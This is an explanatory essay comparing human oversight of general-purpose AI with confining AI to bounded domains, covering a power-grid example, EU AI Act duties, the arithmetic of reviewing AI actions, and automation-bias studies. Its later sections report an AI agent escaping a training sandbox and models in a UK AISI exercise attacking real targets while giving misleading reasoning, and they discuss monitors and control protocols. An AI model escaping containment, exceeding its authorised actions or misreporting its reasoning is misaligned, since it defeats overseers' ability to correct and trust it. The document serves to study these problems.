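# Keeping advanced AI under human control or confining it to bounded domains

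## The two strategies and the terms for comparing them

Human control and confinement are two broad strategies for limiting the danger from very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Under human control, developers may build systems that can attempt almost anything, but people keep the ability to see, correct and stop what those systems do. Under confinement, each system has one defined job, such as running a power grid or diagnosing disease, and can do little else. Both strategies aim mainly to prevent loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. They also apply to more ordinary harms, such as accidents and misuse.

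Suppose a company runs a regional electricity grid. Its control room has to keep supply equal to demand from second to second, because a large enough mismatch can damage equipment and cause a blackout. The company wants AI to help, and it has two options.

It could use a general-purpose agent and supervise it. Such an agent can follow written instructions to forecast demand, schedule power plants, negotiate with suppliers, draft the maintenance plan and answer the regulator's letters. Operators review its proposals, approve the important steps, and can overrule it or switch it off. This is human oversight, in which people monitor a system and have the knowledge, time, authority and means to correct or stop it. Safety depends on those people, who can stop a bad plan before the agent carries it out if they understand the plan and can act in time.

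Or the company could install a controller that can only balance supply and demand. The controller uses grid measurements to adjust generators and batteries within ranges that engineers set beforehand. It has no email account and cannot write code or place orders. This is confinement, which means restricting what a system can do, access or be used for to a defined domain. The domain is bounded if its limits are specified and the system should have no significant effect outside them. Nobody approves each adjustment, since the grid changes too fast for that. Safety depends on the boundary and on how much damage the controller could do within it.

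### General-purpose AI, narrow AI and agents

The controller is an example of narrow AI, as are chess programs and image recognisers. A narrow system is built for one defined task and can do little else, but it can be powerful at that task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that engineers could probably devise a score for success at nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, and train a narrow system to beat people at it.

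General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, attempts almost any task that someone can describe to it in words. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. The breadth of these systems is partly a by-product of training the underlying models to predict text. Text records people doing every sort of task, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up some ability at those tasks.

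The two kinds differ in how much engineers can know in advance, which is useful for thinking about safety. Aguirre separates a system's scope (the areas it applies to), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results (the actual outputs). A chess program may find moves that no human could predict, but it will go on playing chess, so only its results are unpredictable. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. The grid company's engineers cannot say which battery the controller will draw on at three in the morning, but they know it will draw on a battery or a generator. They cannot list the possibilities in this way for the general-purpose agent. Confinement tries to design systems for which engineers can make such a list, while oversight has to rely on watching what the system does because they have no list.

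An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, whereas many other systems only provide information and leave a person to decide what to do with it. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding each step. With increasing autonomy, the grid company's agent might draft orders for approval, place small orders itself, or run the whole night shift alone.

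Long tasks are hard for an unreliable system because errors compound. If each of twenty steps succeeds 97 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 54 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Modest gains in reliability can therefore turn an assistant that needs constant help into an agent that people are willing to let work unsupervised.

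### Three properties and where they meet

Aguirre argues that the danger is concentrated in systems that combine high levels of three properties: autonomy, generality (how wide a range of tasks a system can do), and intelligence (by which he means competence at cognitive tasks). He wrote that, as of early 2025, only humans combined all three. He reads AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as "autonomous general intelligence".

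Capability, generality and autonomy should matter more together than separately, because a system that lacks any one of them faces an obstacle to causing harm that a system with all three does not. A capable, general system with no autonomy can draft a harmful plan, but a person has to carry it out. A capable, autonomous system that is narrow has few ways to act outside its field. A general, autonomous system that is bad at its tasks will mostly fail where people can see it.

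In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, Aguirre gives examples of the systems he considers least worrying. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but neither capable nor autonomous. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at one game and very controllable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he thinks managing them requires major efforts. He does not call everything outside the triple overlap safe. He compares such systems to a chainsaw, which can take your leg off but is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

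This argument is conceptual, and there are no agreed units of autonomy or generality with which to test it. It also leaves out what the system is connected to. As the grid example shows, a controller with almost no generality can still black out a city. The three properties are a better guide to the risk of losing control of AI altogether than to the risk of a bad accident.

Oversight mainly limits an AI's autonomy, while confinement mainly limits its generality. The supervised agent at the grid company may be as general and intelligent as its makers can manage, but it is safer because it does not act alone. The controller may be superhuman at balancing and act all day without asking anyone, but it is safer because balancing is all it can do. Since each strategy can leave the property limited by the other high, the two can weaken in different ways. An operator who has approved four hundred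 sensible proposals may stop reading them, which increases the agent's autonomy without anyone deciding to do so. A manager who finds the controller useful may connect it to the electricity market and then to the maintenance system, extending it beyond the domain that the engineers analysed.

Neither strategy by itself limits how intelligent the AI can be. The company could also use both, by having a person supervise a confined controller or by letting a general-purpose agent reach the grid only through narrow, well-tested tools. Aguirre's proposal also combines the two strategies, allowing composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts work together.

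### Where the ideas came from

Both strategies are older than today's AI systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted that passage for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

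Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to take it or ask for another. He described the agent and the tool as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and the likely consequences. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate calculating from executing, and that such a tool would have no motive to trick anyone. It could also be fully general. Karnofsky's tool AI, meaning AI that informs or serves a human decision and stays controllable, was therefore a proposal about autonomy, and its closest descendant is human oversight.

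Readers immediately objected that a tool is easy to turn into an agent, and that people would do so because a system that acts on its own is faster than one that waits for a person. Gwern Branwen later made this case at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, adding that people can misuse even a tool that stays confined. Karnofsky had partly anticipated the pressure to build agents. He argued that if people launch unsafe agents in a race for power, the remedy is security measures that stop them.

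Later events have given both sides some support. The first widely used general-purpose systems worked mostly as tools, as Karnofsky expected, but by 2025 the major companies were shifting their effort to autonomous agents, according to Aguirre. Karnofsky's 2012 account is outdated in one respect, because he had in mind software whose steps programmers write and can inspect. A modern model consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can read as a program, so a display step no longer guarantees a faithful report of the calculation.

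The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the field differently, into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world or by installing tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, since a much more intelligent system might find its way around any barrier. Confinement is almost entirely capability control. Oversight uses both methods, because an off switch limits an agent's capability, while training the agent to accept being switched off shapes its motivation.

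A closer precedent for confinement is the engineer Eric Drexler's work. Researchers had typically pictured superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, as a single mind pursuing a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that this picture was based on an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed instead "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including developing further services. The collection could be as general as anyone liked without any single system being general. The grid company, for example, would use one service for forecasting, another for balancing and a third for planning repairs.

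### Why the choice is pressing in December 2026

For most of this history, the argument concerned machines that did not exist, but that has changed quickly. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as arriving amid a spate of hacks that people had carried out, or were suspected of carrying out, with AI. Companies also run their most capable models as agents. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

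These developments remove an unintended safeguard. General-purpose systems of the early 2020s had little autonomy, largely, according to Aguirre, because they were not skilled enough for anyone to entrust them with complex actions. Frontier models are now general and highly capable, so any limit on their autonomy increasingly has to be deliberate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that the technology may be close to recursive self-improvement, in which models build more powerful successors without human involvement. If Amodei is right, there is little time to decide.

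Company leaders now endorse human control in public. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives of three leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, amid warnings that AI could "slip beyond human control". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the council that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control. In early November he went further, writing on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress in AI (quoted in Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*).

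The fullest version is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

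In terms of the three properties, this is human oversight with an adjustable cap on the systems' intelligence, set so that the overseers can keep up. It is not confinement, because the systems would stay general.

The value of the endorsement is open to doubt. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests that the companies are willing to give something up. But Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also continued to release more advanced models.

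### Four questions for comparing the strategies

A supervised agent and a confined controller are hard to compare directly because they do different amounts of work and go wrong in different ways. Asking the same four questions about each makes them comparable.

The strategies can be compared by the benefits they provide. The controller only balances the grid. The agent might also find a cheaper way to expand the grid, but it loses some of its advantage if operators must check everything it does.

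The two strategies differ in the harms they avoid. A boundary that holds rules out whole classes of accident, including ones nobody thought of, while oversight catches the errors that overseers recognise. Neither deals fully with dual use, which means that the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, knowing how to keep a power grid stable is close to knowing how to bring one down.

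The two strategies need different upkeep. Oversight requires trained, attentive people for as long as the system runs, and they have to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. A boundary needs less attention from hour to hour, but someone has to retest it whenever the system or its surroundings change, and has to refuse requests to widen it.

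When a system fails, the main concern is whether it is interruptible, meaning that people can stop it before its effects become unacceptable. Operators may have only seconds to act if the controller fails, though they know which equipment to disconnect. If the agent's supervisors miss something, they may have days to notice it but no clear idea of everything the agent has affected.

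## What human control over an AI system requires

People control an AI system if they can find out what it is doing and can change or stop it before its effects become unacceptable. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), similarly defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways. Oversight is the work people do to exercise that ability, and it can continue after they have lost it, for example when operators keep approving plans they no longer understand.

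*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. The paper calls oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so putting a name on an approval form is not enough. Control also depends on the type of fault. The grid company's operators may be able to catch a bad maintenance plan days ahead but be unable to catch a bad switching command that takes effect in a fifth of a second.

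### Four levels of control

The closest kind of control is approving individual actions. The grid company's agent drafts an order to start a gas plant, and nothing happens until an operator accepts it. Engineers call this a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises it and steps in when something looks wrong. People can also keep the ability to shut a system down, even if nobody watches it closely. They also decide whether to build or install the system at all, what to use it for and when to withdraw it. This broad authority is called human-in-command.

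The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list all three "human" terms (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command), but people use them loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates them with clinical trials. In its in-the-loop example, AI selects candidates for a trial and a researcher confirms the selection. In its on-the-loop example, AI processes reports of non-serious side effects and escalates the cases it cannot handle. In its in-command example, a researcher approves, changes or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. What a person can do, and when, is more informative than the label a supplier uses.

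Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend a human in the loop when risk is high or medium, and on the loop when it is low. The grid controller does not fit this scheme, because it is high-risk but too fast for anyone to approve each adjustment. Its operators have to rely on supervision, shutdown and the ranges engineers set beforehand.

Shutting down an AI system does not undo what it has already done, such as placing orders or sending emails. Shutdown can also cause harm if people depend on the system. If an AI balances a power grid, for example, switching it off without a replacement would leave nothing to do that job, so a useful off switch has to hand control to a simpler controller or a person.

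Deciding whether to build a system is the only one of the four levels that does not require people to be able to stop the system once it exists. Altman's statement to the UN Security Council belongs to this level because it concerns what developers must show before they train a system.

Most organisations need several levels of oversight. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist who uses it is not necessarily its overseer. A senior radiologist may correct individual results, while a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of scans. No single scan would reveal such a decline, and correcting one result would not fix it, so someone has to be able to order retraining.

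### When oversight works

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to study it, the authority to intervene, and some way to change what happens. Without these, they write, approval becomes "largely formal". Reviewers must also be able to understand the evidence.

Suppose the grid company's agent proposes switching off a transformer for repairs one evening. The plan relies on an old map, which shows a second power line to a hospital district. The company took that line down last year, so the repair would cut off the district. An operator has to approve the plan, and there are five ways in which this check can fail:

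- The operator lacks usable evidence. The screen says "routine maintenance, low risk" and does not show that the plan depends on the second line. Ten thousand lines of logs would be no better.
- The operator lacks time. The map is on the screen, but comparing it with the current one takes five minutes and the next proposal arrives in one.
- The operator lacks competence. Someone trained only to schedule repair crews may look at the right map and not see that the district has lost its backup.
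- The operator lacks authority. The operator spots the mistake, but only the maintenance manager may refuse a plan, and the manager has gone home.
- The operator lacks a means of changing the outcome. The operator rejects the plan, but the button only cancels the repair crew, and the agent has already scheduled the switching command.

In each case the company can truthfully say that a person reviewed the plan. More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another. For example, an expert with an hour to review a command still cannot stop it if there is no cancel button.

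An overseer who meets all five requirements above can still fail. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Two of them, knowledge of the system and the power to affect it, overlap with the list above. The others are self-control, which an overseer can lose through fatigue or threats, and fitting intentions. Poor working conditions can reduce an overseer's motivation, and in an extreme case the overseer may be a saboteur.

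How demanding these conditions are depends on the overseer's task. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult aims. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires knowing the current situation well enough to continue. In error detection, the person has to notice a wrong output even though the system is still running. The most difficult aim is synergy, where the person overrules the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. An operator who can take over the grid in an emergency may therefore still be a poor judge of the agent's maintenance plans.

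### Alignment, corrigibility and accountability

People often use "control" interchangeably with three other terms, although a system can have any of these properties without the others.

An AI system is aligned if its aims are good, but an aligned system could still be outside anyone's control. If a power company lost all access to an agent that happened to run its grid well, nothing bad would follow until circumstances changed or the agent's aims turned out to be slightly wrong, but then nobody could fix it. People can also control a misaligned system if they check its work properly and can block its actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes control protocols by Greenblatt and colleagues that are designed to hold even if a language model deliberately works against them. Korbak and colleagues have set out how a developer could argue that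 such techniques make a potentially misaligned model safe enough to deploy. According to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument of this kind.

A corrigible system lets people change its goals or switch it off, and does not resist or mislead them. This makes control much easier, but it does not help if nobody notices a fault. People can also control a system that is not corrigible, at least if it is weak, because a circuit breaker works whatever the software is trying to do. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, treats both control and corrigibility as desirable. Its preamble, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, says that, where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, which provide control, and should be "responsive to the human operator", which is close to corrigibility.

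Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome afterwards. It can improve control by giving managers a reason to pay for good oversight, but it does not stop harm while it is happening. The wrong person can also get the blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning about the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, in which the people nearest to an AI system are blamed for failures they could not have understood. The operator whose reject button did not work would be one of them. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious danger of badly designed oversight, because people have "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

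### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems only, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

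The provider has to enable the people in charge of oversight, as appropriate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

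For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

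*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires human oversight in addition to risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14, which covers approval, supervision and shutdown, particularly addresses the risks that remain after the other requirements are met. Other parts of the Act, such as its list of prohibited practices, address whether a system should exist at all.

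As of December 2026, no company has to comply with either article. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

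Even then, many systems will be exempt. A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs a controller in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without any duty under Article 14.

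It is also unclear which of the grid company's systems the law would cover. Under the amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), tools used solely for purposes such as optimising performance are not safety components, but a system is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The balancing controller would probably qualify. Draft guidance on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes software that only forecasts demand, as well as software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. But it includes software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. A company would probably struggle to distinguish reliably between these two kinds of anomaly detection. A general-purpose agent is even harder to classify, since the company may use it for both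 forecasts and switching plans on the same day.

Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what a reviewer needs: evidence, competence, authority and a means of stopping the system. Neither explicitly mentions time to do the review, though the "support" that deployers must give their overseers might include it.

### How much one reviewer can check

Time limits how many of an AI's actions people can review. If the grid company's agent takes 600 actions an hour, for example, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check one properly, the reviewer can check 30 actions an hour, or 5 percent of the total. Checking every action would take 20 reviewers working at once without breaks. If the agent had to wait for a single reviewer to approve each action, it would slow to 30 actions an hour and lose most of its usefulness.

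Suppose that 2 percent of the actions are faulty, or 12 an hour, and that the reviewer recognises 80 percent of the faults they check. The share of all faults caught is the share that reaches the reviewer times the share the reviewer recognises. With 30 actions an hour picked at random, that is 5 percent times 80 percent, or 4 percent. The reviewer stops about one fault every two hours, and more than eleven an hour get through.

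The company could instead send the reviewer the 30 riskiest actions. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend focusing attention on the decisions with the most potential impact. If those 30 actions contain half of the faults, the reviewer catches 40 percent of all faults, ten times as many as with random review.

| Review arrangement | Faults reviewed per hour | Faults caught per hour | Faults missed per hour |
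|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 30 random actions | 0.6 | 0.48 | 11.52 |
| One reviewer, 30 riskiest actions | 6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Twenty reviewers, all 600 actions | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

The reviewer's mistakes hardly matter when few of the faults get reviewed. Under random review, a reviewer who never missed anything would catch 5 percent of faults instead of 4. The company would gain far more from choosing better actions to review than from retraining the reviewer. When people review everything, their mistakes are the only reason faults get through. If a second reviewer checked the same 30 risky actions and made mistakes independently of the first, misses would fall from one in five to one in twenty-five, and the company would catch roughly one more fault an hour. It would do better to give the second reviewer the next 30 actions on the list instead if those contain more than 1.2 faults.

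All of this depends on how well the company can identify risky actions. If the agent ranks its own actions by risk, it will place mistakes it does not recognise near the bottom. *The Oversight Game* models how a person and an agent could divide the work when checking takes effort, and proves that a safe arrangement with minimal oversight exists. But the proof assumes that both share a goal of limiting safety violations and the effort spent on checking, so it relies on a degree of alignment.

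The company could test its ranking by keeping some of the reviews random. Five random reviews an hour would add up to 40 in an eight-hour shift. These would reveal no faults in about half of all shifts, and about three faults on average over five shifts. Several weeks of random reviews would be enough to show whether the ranking is missing many faults.

AI could also help people check more, and researchers have worked for years on "scalable oversight", which tries to make limited human supervision go further. However, *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports finding no research on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

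One fault in a power grid may do more damage than a thousand others, so the number of faults is not the best measure. Suppose that one fault an hour could black out a district, and that the ranking always puts it among the 30 actions under review. The reviewer still misses one in five, so almost five dangerous actions a day would reach the grid. The company would also need protection that does not depend on anyone's attention, such as a switch that will not open if opening it would cut off power to a hospital.

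## Whether human oversight holds as systems grow more capable

The case for human oversight rests on three premises:

- Overseers can tell good work from bad.
- What they see reflects what the system is doing.
- They use their power to refuse when something looks wrong.

If all three premises hold, people can stop a dangerous plan even when the AI behind it is untrustworthy. If any one fails, the other two are not much help. A company can provide time, training and a working stop button, but it cannot guarantee the premises, and each could become less true as AI improves. The grid company's operators may judge today's maintenance plans well but be unable to judge later ones once the agent knows far more about grids than they do.

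### Whether people can tell good work from bad

Researchers usually test human oversight by showing people an AI's advice and letting them make the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

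On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in nearly all of these experiments.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 percent accurate at every task. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. If so, once AI overtakes its overseers at a task, they will be poor at judging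 when to overrule it.

Human oversight can lower an AI agent's average accuracy and still improve safety. For example, an operator might wrongly reject ten good plans for repairing a power grid but also block one that would have cut power to a hospital.

People may also have done badly because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.3), although the uncertainty range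 includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues caution that the comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so something else may explain the difference.

Overseers need feedback to improve, but they may get little of it on rare, serious failures. Grid operators who review an AI agent's plans find out every day whether a demand forecast was right, but they might go years without finding out whether they would recognise a plan that could collapse the network. The grid company could plant known faults among the agent's proposals and tell operators which ones they missed. This method stops working once nobody at the company knows enough to write a convincing fault.

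Doctors are a good test of oversight because they are skilled and have strong reasons to care about mistakes. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The doctors' median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model mostly failed to benefit from good advice.

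Doctors also follow bad advice from AI. In a later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician, even though its members had taken the course and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

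An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests how large the effect can be. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so the experiment shows how people respond to an error but not how often errors would get through in practice.

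Other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5 percent of an AI system's responses. They usually caught these errors, and assessments by cardiologists and AI together contained fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists did the reporting, the 6.5 percent may leave out errors they missed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This is some evidence against copying, although doctors who ignored the chatbot would produce the same result.

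One likely reason for the difference is how easily the doctor can check the AI's claim. A cardiologist can look up whether a scan report mentions an abnormality, but a radiologist who doubts a mammogram rating has to rate the image again. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify. More capable systems will take on work that is harder to verify, so automation bias could get worse even if overseers stay just as careful.

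### Why a general model may be harder to oversee than a narrow one

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that, in policing, people can oversee a narrow tool, but overseeing a general-purpose model often makes no sense.

A face-matching system checks whether two photographs show the same person. Its builders had to define a correct answer to train it, so they can measure how often it is wrong and whether it errs more often for some groups. The officer who receives a match decides whether it makes sense rather than repeating the comparison. To do this, the officer uses information the system lacks, such as the fact that the suspect was abroad that day.

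When police ask a general-purpose model to analyse a case file, it does the officer's own job. It writes fluent paragraphs like an analyst's, for which there is no agreed error rate. The analysis could mislead by omitting one witness even if every sentence in it is true. To notice the omission, the officer needs to know what a correct analysis would contain. Officers who already know this do not need the model, and the others have to redo the work. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can have the time savings or meaningful review, but not both in full.

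They add that fluent writing lowers a reader's guard. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A well-argued report is some evidence of careful thought when a colleague writes it, but it may not be when a model does.

The argument is weaker wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. A detective might need a day to find a phone number in seized documents, but can confirm it in seconds if a model gives the page. Computers can check a formal mathematical proof however hard it was to discover. The cardiology trial also suggests that experts can review open-ended text and still improve the result. But omissions are hard to check for in this way, and even mechanical checks can miss a lot. Relins and Birks describe research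 by Rein, who found that AI-written code was often unfit for use even when it passed its automated tests.

Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool where one would do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific policing tasks. They would count any tool built on a general-purpose model as general, even if its interface has only one button. They acknowledge that narrow systems have a poor record in criminal justice, but argue that people can measure a narrow tool's failures. If people can also measure a general model's failures in a particular use, such as extracting dates from statements, much of the objection to that use disappears.

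### Whether overseers see what the system is doing

Even an expert who can recognise a bad plan needs accurate information about it. For several years, the most convenient source has been a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. But Relins and Birks cite Turpin and colleagues, who showed that this reasoning often leaves out what determined the answer, and Arcuschin and colleagues, who found the same problem in ordinary use.

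Companies now commonly use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and blocks actions that look harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has been tracking whether such monitoring is likely to keep working. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew partly on 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) added results from AISI's own tests. The researchers reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

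A monitor that reads actions can still catch an agent as it tries to open the wrong switch, but it has less warning if the agent does not write down its plan first.

AISI saw this problem in practice in July 2026, while testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one exercise. In the most severe case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

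*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model's behaviour in simulated versions of the exercise. It found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. An overseer who relied on that reasoning would have found an innocent explanation for a real attack. Asking the model directly was also unreliable, because it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but similar results appeared in models from other companies.

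These findings count more against oversight that depends on what a model writes about itself than against oversight that depends on effects in the world, since unusual network traffic exposed the agents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people can neither contain nor control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities. If Verma is right, confinement has this problem too, because someone still has to notice when a system has crossed its boundary.

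### Whether overseers will refuse

As AI improves, an overseer's objections are less likely to be right. An overseer who is neither lazy nor under pressure from a manager may therefore see a real problem and still let it pass.

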